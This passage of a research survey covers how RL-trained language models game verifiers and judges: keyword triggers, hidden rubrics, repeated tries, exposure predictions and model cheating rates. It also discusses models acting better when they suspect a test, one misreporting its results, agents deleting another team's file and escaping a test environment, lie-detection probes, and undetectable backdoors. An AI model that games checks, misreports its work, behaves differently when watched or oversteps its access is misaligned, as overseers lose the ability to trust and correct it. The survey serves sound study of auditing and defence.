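Both checkpoints followed the verifier more than the leadership, but the late one had a much stronger preference for the verifier. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier approves, so a habit of working out what it will approve increases the model's reward in almost any task.

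For the late checkpoint, the result is a reason to publish a good standard and not a bad one. It already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before the extra training, so learning that the verifier rewards completion changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty reduced the rate to 9%. If a verifier does reward honesty, hiding this from such a model could lose most of the benefit. The 9% figure needs some caution because the researchers suspect that documents about honesty made both copies more honest in general.

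A model may also become more honest only because it expects a verifier to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that such behaviour might not last in situations no verifier covers. A model that follows the verifier's standard will also follow any mistakes in it. If a published medical rubric rewards long answers, a model that reads it may write long answers whether or not patients need them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to see whether later checkpoints had become more responsive to authority in general. They set the verifier, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another in pairs, at four points in the training run. The preference for the verifier grew, while preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks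 and mixed on the other two.

To test the method on models with known loyalties, they also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the verifier, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but it had trouble with the copy trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the verifier on three of four sets of tasks.

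Learning to game tests increased this sensitivity. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to game its tests shifted towards the verifier's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. So the effect of publishing a rubric probably depends on the policy model as well as the rubric. The o3 checkpoints are a poor guide to how often today's released models break promises, since released models normally go through safety training.

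### How often current models cheat

In recent tests, some models cheat much less, and there are very large differences between developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's newest models do best, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists further results from the same ranking.

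| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan publishes the results but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its definition of cheating covers more than fooling a verifier. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

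In July 2026, the UK's AISI found less variation when it looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. All five models cheated at least once (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's ranking and were tested on different tasks, so the two sets of figures don't show how much cheating has declined.

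They also can't show whether knowledge of the verifier makes cheating more common, because neither test varied what the models knew. A small experiment from November 2026 did vary whether the model knew that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

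For Fable 5.2, knowing about the check discouraged gaming. The line revealed only that the benchmark measures behaviour, not how it detects cheating, so a model could learn this much about a verifier without learning its weaknesses. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Warnings had a similar but less reliable effect in the hacking tests by Kouremetis and colleagues. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. But four of the 22 models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. An evaluator who announces a rule against one kind of cheating therefore still has to watch for others.

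If models behave better when they know about a test, a low score in a recognisable test may not carry over to ordinary use. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two have the same score in Gray Swan's ranking. Fable 5.2 also misreported some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. At first peralice believed the model's account and thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged honest work.

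Models can also recognise a test without being told. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained strong internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Running the same tasks with and without an announcement, as peralice did, would give a partial answer. But a model that already suspects a test may behave well in both versions, so a small difference would not prove that it behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking.

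## Gaming a verifier that cannot be seen

A policy model can game a verifier without knowing anything about it. If the model submits many answers and is trained on which ones pass, it can learn to exploit the verifier's errors from the verdicts alone. An owner can hide the rubric, the code and the weights, but the verifier must still give verdicts to be useful.

### Trying until something passes

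The simplest way to game a hidden verifier is to keep submitting answers until one passes. At a false-accept rate of 1%, 100 independent wrong answers have a 63% chance of including at least one that passes. A developer may just let a model write programs for a hard task until one passes the tests, and keep that one.

On a hard task, such a pass is weak evidence that the answer is right. Even if the same verifier accepts every right answer, only half of the answers it approves are right when the model is right 1% of the time, and only 9% are right when the model is right 0.1% of the time. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

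A few attempts do little harm if the verifier is good. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), false accepts lower the chance of ending up with a right answer by at most the number of attempts times the false-accept rate. At a rate of 0.1%, that limit is one percentage point for ten attempts but 100 points for 1,000 attempts, which is no protection. Asking a judge about the same answer twice helps less than one might hope, because its errors on a single answer are not independent.

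Across a set of problems, the model solves the easy ones in its first few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that wrong answers therefore pass more often as the number of attempts grows. If a wrong answer that passes does harm, as a hidden bug does, extra attempts soon do more harm than good, and if the harm is great enough, it is best not to try at all. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found more wrong ones among those that had taken many attempts. Language-model judges doing the same recheck missed some of them. Anyone relying on a pass therefore needs to know how many failures came before it.

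### How training spreads an approved error

Someone who resubmits answers by hand starts afresh each time. Reinforcement learning makes whatever passed more likely next time. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and the training program compares their scores:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

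Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong, and the verifier approves one. The approved answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. These values would be the same if the approved answer were right. If the verifier approves six of the eight, each approved answer gets an advantage of only 0.58. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from the problem.

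A small bias in favour of one kind of wrong answer can build up quickly. Suppose that kind initially makes up 0.5% of the model's answers and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. Its share rises to 37% after 50 steps and almost 99% after 100.

Random errors don't build up like this. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions during training. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct verdicts. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

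In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic errors by planting them in a verifier for sums with decimal numbers. They made the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain keyword, right or wrong, and didn't tell the model the word. With an accurate verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. With one keyword, it learned to start its answers with the word and still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. With another, it began writing imitation program code and making up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

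The verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted these results. Even a very low initial false-accept rate could lead to collapse, because the rate rises as the model learns to produce whatever triggers the error. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only held the model back, while a one-sided version, which made fewer errors, led to collapse. Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that wrongly rejected answers depending on their format. This only delayed learning, since the model could switch to another format.

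A model can find a planted error only if it sometimes produces the trigger on its own and gains by doing so. When a keyword worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers gave judges eight hidden biases, and policy models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Faults that nobody planted can be just as harmful. With one real judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed as the model began submitting worthless outputs that the judge approved.

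### Training on a hidden rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the same process with rubrics like those used to grade medical advice. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using scores from a judge that graded each answer against a rubric written for that question. The model received only the user's question, not the rubric or the judge's explanations.

The researchers ran this training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The training did not use the panel's verdicts, so if the judge marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed, the judge was probably wrong.

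Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion isn't counted as rejected if even one panel member agrees with the judge, so the true rate is probably higher.

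| Questions | Judge used in training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Scientific | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Scientific | Strong | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

An ordinary test before training would have made the weak judge look much better than it proved to be during training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The scores it gave kept rising almost to the last step, while the model's score on HealthBench, which a different judge graded, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Exploitation rose by much the same amount in policy models with two and four times as many parameters.

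Hiding the rubric did not prevent gaming. It may have slowed it, but the study had no model trained with the rubric visible for comparison. Hiding the rubric also withheld useful guidance, since the model could meet most of the criteria once it knew what they were. When the researchers put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave its answers an average score of 0.75. Without the rubric, the average was 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised it above 0.38.

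An answer can meet the criteria without being good advice, though. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9, and the answers became nearly three times as long.

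A better judge can't fix this, because the fault is in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than they can list all the ways it might mislead. An auditor who checked only whether the judge applied the rubric correctly would have found few mistakes and missed the problem. To find it, someone has to compare the answers without the rubric.

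Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, and the panel consisted of AI models, which may miss some of the same errors as the judge. The panel members agreed with human experts about as well as the strong judge did. The contrast between weak and strong judges is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Predicting which error a model will exploit

If a verifier has several weaknesses, its owner would like to know which one a policy model will find. The obvious guess is the one with the highest false-accept rate. But the verifier never gets the chance to approve a wrong answer that the model never writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a quantity they call exposure:

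exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers that follow the pattern) × (judge's false-accept rate for the pattern)

This is the expected number of undeserved approvals the pattern receives per step when training begins. The researchers tested 14 known patterns, all non-answers that some judges wrongly accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. They measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems. To see how often the policy model produced each pattern, they drew 4,000 answers from it for each set of problems.

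One of their runs had two main candidates:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy model's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Judge's false-accept rate | 61% | 90% |
| Expected approvals per step, out of 256 answers | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Someone who had tested only the judge would have expected the model to exploit pattern B. Based on exposure, the model would be expected to exploit A first, at around step 82 and probably between steps 44 and 153. It began to exploit A at step 60 and never exploited B.

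The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the model exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-accept rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, that pattern ranked highest on neither of the two factors separately. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training began, and the predictions, based on exposure, were correct about the first exploited pattern in nine.

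A judge's overall accuracy was an even worse guide to whether the policy model would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy model's ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge was far more likely to accept certain non-answers, but these were too rare among ordinary answers to affect its score.

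All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is probably because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so an undeserved approval earns a larger advantage when few answers pass. In these runs, that advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A test that uses only easy problems could therefore miss the exploitation.

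The researchers also blocked individual patterns with a fixed rule, as an owner might after discovering a fault. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-accept rate, but the model exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited before. When they blocked that pattern instead, the model moved to another within 10 or 20 more steps. Exposure predicts only the first pattern exploited, and in several runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

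These results come from a policy model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which produced the patterns unprompted in just 19 of its 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by training the model on examples of them beforehand. Planted examples made up about a quarter of this training data in most runs, and between 3% and 3.8% in six of the later runs. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But real training data can contain such examples by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the solutions that six models learned from involved gaming. Two of the models then began to game the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

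Even with these limits, the experiment strengthens the case for testing closed verifiers from outside. The method needs the judge's verdicts and samples of the policy model's answers, but not the judge's prompt or weights. Unlike an ordinary audit of a verifier, it also needs access to the policy model as it is just before training, a version developers seldom publish. The auditor also has to know which patterns to look for, and a larger model may find one that nobody has listed.

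The number of verdicts also matters. In the main runs, the verifier had approved a pattern between 234 and 804 times before the pattern became much more frequent, and each run supplied up to 76,800 verdicts. The owner of an outside benchmark can limit submissions so that no developer gets nearly that many, and hidden tests that return no result give a model nothing to learn from. A developer who trains on a verifier can't limit verdicts this way, because they are the training signal.

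### Errors that do not spread

Not every false accept leads to more gaming. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP collection. One group of runs used MBPP's own tests, about three per task, which are known to let wrong programs through. An otherwise identical group used a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

The lenient tests inflated the training scores by 8.4 percentage points. But the share of wrongly approved programs did not grow over 400 steps, or when Zhang doubled the training length. On new tasks, the two groups' pass rates differed by only 0.2 points. Nearly half of the wrongly approved programs had real bugs, so faulty tests in the stricter set don't fully explain the result.

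A plausible explanation is that these errors had little in common. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass the three tests for one task, but writing such programs doesn't help with the next task. The non-answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiment worked on problem after problem, so each approval made the model more likely to use the same trick on other problems. Zhang's models were small and the tasks short, so training a stronger model for longer could turn out differently.

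Here too, a test before training largely predicted the tasks where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the lenient tests but failed the stricter ones.

Predicting when gaming will take over is harder than predicting where it will start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers gamed the test. Models that gamed more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. The order of the tasks, the learning rate, the number of answers per task and chance all affected the timing.

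Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, game or fail each task as training proceeds. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when gaming would begin in a model with 4 billion under eight different training plans. Its predictions were typically off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, because individual runs vary so much. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the tasks, which let the model train almost twice as long before gaming took over. The method needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector for the gaming, so an outside auditor could hardly use it without the developer's help.

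### Discovery and repair in Gaia2

Training sometimes reveals a weakness that nobody thought to test for. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which AI agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's ID and uses a language model to judge free text.

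In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used an early version of this verifier to train an agent. In the search tasks, the only action the verifier checked was sending the user an answer. The agent learned to send increasingly convoluted text with no useful content, and the judge approved it. The researchers added a general check on message style, and this kind of gaming stopped in later experiments.

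Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering reference solutions and checking whether the verdict changed when it should. But they write that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". They also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs by agents based on various models. It agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it approved were successful. Of the runs approved by a judge that received all the criteria in a single prompt, only 53% were successful. The 99% figure may not hold for an agent that trains against the verifier.

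A repair may also cover only the faults that someone has already found. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained a judge to reject the non-answers that policy models had discovered. False accepts fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed before did so again. But a fresh search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

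## What an auditor learns from a verifier's internals

A new search can find faults that earlier tests missed, and an auditor might hope to find them sooner by looking inside the verifier. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that deeper access makes audits better, but they did not run the same audit with and without it. Goyal and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026 and found that internals were decisive for some audit questions and almost useless for others.

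### Trading access for data and compute

An auditor who can't see a model's internals may be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues therefore varied three resources together: access (how many of the model's layers the auditor sees), data (how many queries the auditor can make) and compute (how large a detection program the auditor can train).

The probe, or detection program, is a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and answers the audit question. The researchers trained probes on cases with known answers and tested them on new cases, for every combination of the three resources on a grid. They then drew level curves, which join combinations that work equally well, as contour lines on a map join points of equal height. Suppose an auditor who has 100 queries and sees one hidden layer does as well as one who has 2,000 queries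 and sees none. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so a company that refuses to show the hidden layer could offer 1,900 extra queries instead.

Drawing such a grid requires full access and known answers, which an ordinary auditor doesn't have, so researchers have to draw it in advance as a guide to what auditors should ask for. Each point is a lower bound, since a better probe might achieve more with the same resources.

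Two of the three tasks in the study used small yes-or-no classifiers, the models most like verifiers. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters, so it was far simpler than most real verifiers.

In one of these tasks, the auditor had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

For a judge, the groups could be essays in English and in Spanish. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers with gaps of different sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. False-accept and false-reject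 rates are also averages of verdicts, so an auditor measuring them should probably ask for more labelled outputs before asking for the weights.

The result was very different when the auditor had to check whether the owner was reporting the classifier's real responses. In this task, which used 1,500 classifiers, the owner sometimes replaced the response to a query with the response to another input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a very similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The owner of a safety classifier could similarly report the verdict on a harmless reply when the auditor had submitted a harmful one.

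The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector, given one falsified and one honest response at random, finds the falsified one more suspicious:

AUROC = P(suspicion score of falsified response > suspicion score of honest response)

Ties count as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

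Probes given only the yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that later layers have lost, and a probe can detect that these details don't fit the query.

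The probes judged each response separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether an auditor could catch the owner by comparing answers to related queries. The owner also handed over genuine activations from the other input. Forged activations that fit the query would be harder to detect, although Goyal and colleagues expect forging several layers to be harder than flipping a prediction. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run the query themselves and wouldn't need a probe.

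The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and separate instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

| Transcripts for training the probe | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
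|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts, and the best result required both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. These figures are averages, and the models differed greatly. Probes that used only the text of the replies reached 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule about how much access auditors need could therefore suit one model and not another.

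With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, the model denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it normally gives, and on this kind the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often worsened the results on new kinds of lie. The probes may have partly learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie, which does not help when it lies for another reason. An auditor who trained a probe on a judge's known errors could have the same problem with new kinds of error.

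Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. They describe an investigation in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

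### Biases in reward models

A reward model scores any text, so an auditor can learn a lot by changing the text and seeing how the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, four of them among the best available.

One test for length bias paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, and then with a longer version of the same correct answer. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. Of the five models tested, the oldest chose it more often when it was longer. Several newer models chose it less often when it was longer, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and overcorrected.

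| Change to the text | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| A correct answer begins with an expression of doubt | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| The correct answer moves to another place in a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | The reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they otherwise got right |
| The reply resembles a particular language model's writing | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 on average but 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

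None of these measurements required access to a reward model's internals. Fein and colleagues used the internals to repair the biases. For each one, they calculated the average activation on texts with the feature, such as an expression of doubt, and subtracted the average on texts without it. This gives a direction **p**, scaled to length 1, which they then removed from every activation **h**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

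The edit greatly reduced the length and doubt biases, and reduced position bias in three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. But the edit could not stop a reward model from favouring users' wrong suggestions without either making it less likely to favour their correct ones or causing other harm. This suggests that the bias overlaps with information the reward model needs, which an auditor could hardly have learned from the scores. An owner who knew this would look for a more fundamental repair.

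Fein and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to test for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest them. This explainer reads two replies to the same prompt and proposes, in plain words, why a reward model scored one higher, for example because it sounds more confident. Another language model adds that feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both again. If the lower-scoring reply's score rises and the other's falls, the explanation passes, and the researchers train the explainer to produce more like it.

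After this training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models. Most still failed, so an auditor should test an explanation before relying on it.

From 50 pairs of replies, the tool identified six suspected biases in one reward model. These included biases toward padding, repeating details the user had supplied, and adding precise-looking figures about uncertainty. He and colleagues then trained the reward model further on examples in which the worse reply had one of these features. Its score on a benchmark of resistance to gaming rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so knowledge of the biases accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

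The search needs only the scores, so an outside auditor could run it on a closed reward model. Correcting what the search finds requires the weights.

### A bias that the first test missed

Testing by changing the text works only if the auditor changes the right thing. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compares a standard black-box test for bias with one that changes the model's activations directly. The language models in the study made simulated decisions about people, such as loan applicants, and did not grade AI outputs. But a language-model judge uses the same kind of network, so the method could also test a judge for biases such as favouring a certain style.

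In one task, Llama-3.1-8B assessed 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. When the researchers changed the stated gender, the average probability of a "bad" rating moved by less than one percentage point. For the white-box test, they left gender out of the applications and found the direction in the model's activations that separates feminine from masculine language. They pushed the activations along this direction by varying amounts and measured how steeply the answers changed:

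sensitivity = (change in probability of "bad") ÷ (change in the size of the push)

The sensitivity was about five percentage points, and masculine activations led to more "bad" ratings. This figure is a slope, while the black-box figure is a difference between groups, so the two are not exactly comparable. Changing the activations might also create a bias that the model doesn't show in normal use.

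Cyberey and colleagues therefore ran a better black-box test, in which applicants had first names but no stated gender. With the most strongly masculine and feminine names, the difference was 4.3 points, close to the white-box result. When they also included names that were only 90% male or female, the difference fell to 1.3 points. A black-box test could detect the bias, but the standard test was set up in a way that missed it, and the researchers had reason to keep testing because of what they found in the internals.

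A second case is less convincing. Saul-7B, a legal language model, had to decide from a sample of defendants' speech whether to convict them. A black-box comparison of dialects found a difference of about 2.5 points in conviction rates, while the white-box test found a sensitivity of about 20 points against Black defendants. When the researchers derived the direction from another dataset, the sensitivity fell to less than 5 points. Stating the defendant's race in the prompt produced a difference of almost 15 points the other way. White-box results therefore also depend on how the auditor designs the test, and no outside test confirmed the larger figure here. On two other tasks, university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found little bias, which is some evidence that the white-box test doesn't find bias everywhere.

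To test whether such tools work, researchers often plant a fault in a model so that they know what an auditor should find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show that the results depend on how the fault is planted. They trained 163 versions of a language model to give medical answers biased by the patient's gender, age or race, and had an AI auditor look for the bias. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one of them lowered the auditor's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

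How much a tool revealed also varied with how well the model had kept its general abilities during the extra training. A tool may therefore work better or worse on a real verifier than on a model with a planted fault.

### Rubrics and written reasoning

A rubric or a judge's written reasoning is much easier to read than a list of activations. An owner might offer either one to explain the judge's verdicts, but neither reliably shows how the judge reached them.

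Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges follow their rubric on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If a judge bases its verdict on the rubric, its five scores should predict that verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted formulas that combine the five scores and calculated how much of the variation in verdicts they failed to explain:

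unexplained share = (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the average verdict)

| Judge | Unexplained share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with written reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with written reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this variation may be legitimate. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject at hand, and a formula with fixed weights can't capture weights that change from question to question. But this is unlikely to explain nearly all of DeepSeek's verdicts. The percentages also come from older judges on a single benchmark, so they may not apply to current judges.

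The judges also hardly distinguished between the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so a reply that did well on style usually did well on correctness too. The scores contained little more than one general impression, although someone who read the rubric would expect five separate assessments.

The benchmark's published ranking hid these problems. It converts verdicts into Elo ratings, and after this conversion the five criteria seemed to explain almost all the variation. An outsider would have needed the individual scores and verdicts to discover the problems.

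Sentences in a judge's instructions that have nothing to do with the rubric can also change its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 replies to classify as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added a sentence telling the judge that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the replies, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

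The largest shift was in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on subtly harmful replies. The model marked 33.1% of them as unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. It became more lenient, although one would expect the prospect of release to make a judge stricter. Of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, type of reply and stated consequence, 58 showed greater leniency or no change. Gupta and colleagues count "no change" as lenient in their significance test, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it was. Some judges, for example, became slightly stricter on openly harmful replies.

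Of the three judges, only DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote out its reasoning. The researchers searched this reasoning for keywords about the stated consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. A keyword search can miss indirect references, and the result covers only one model, but it suggests that someone reading the reasoning would have seen no sign that the added sentence affected the verdicts.

Written reasoning sometimes reveals a bias. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ordinary questioning worked best on the models that often mentioned the planted bias in their reasoning. AISI also found OpenAI's monitor easier to test once it could read the monitor's reasoning. An auditor can therefore use the reasoning to find leads, but a factor the reasoning doesn't mention may still have had an effect. A more reliable check is to run the judge with and without the suspect sentence in its instructions,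 which requires permission to read and change them.

### A dishonest builder

Most of these methods look for faults that nobody has tried to hide. A builder who wants to hide one has a large advantage, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well in the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and it could sell these approvals. If a contractor built a verifier with such a backdoor, anyone with the key could get a bad output accepted.

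Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test *T* treats honest and backdoored models almost identically:

|P(*T* flags an honestly trained model) − P(*T* flags a backdoored model)| ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An auditor with unlimited time, which no real auditor has, might still find the backdoor.

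"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves one theorem about auditors with black-box access and another about auditors with white-box access. The black-box theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The theorem shows that a builder can add a backdoor such that no efficient search finds even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. An auditor who inspects the weights might notice that the model contains something extra, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

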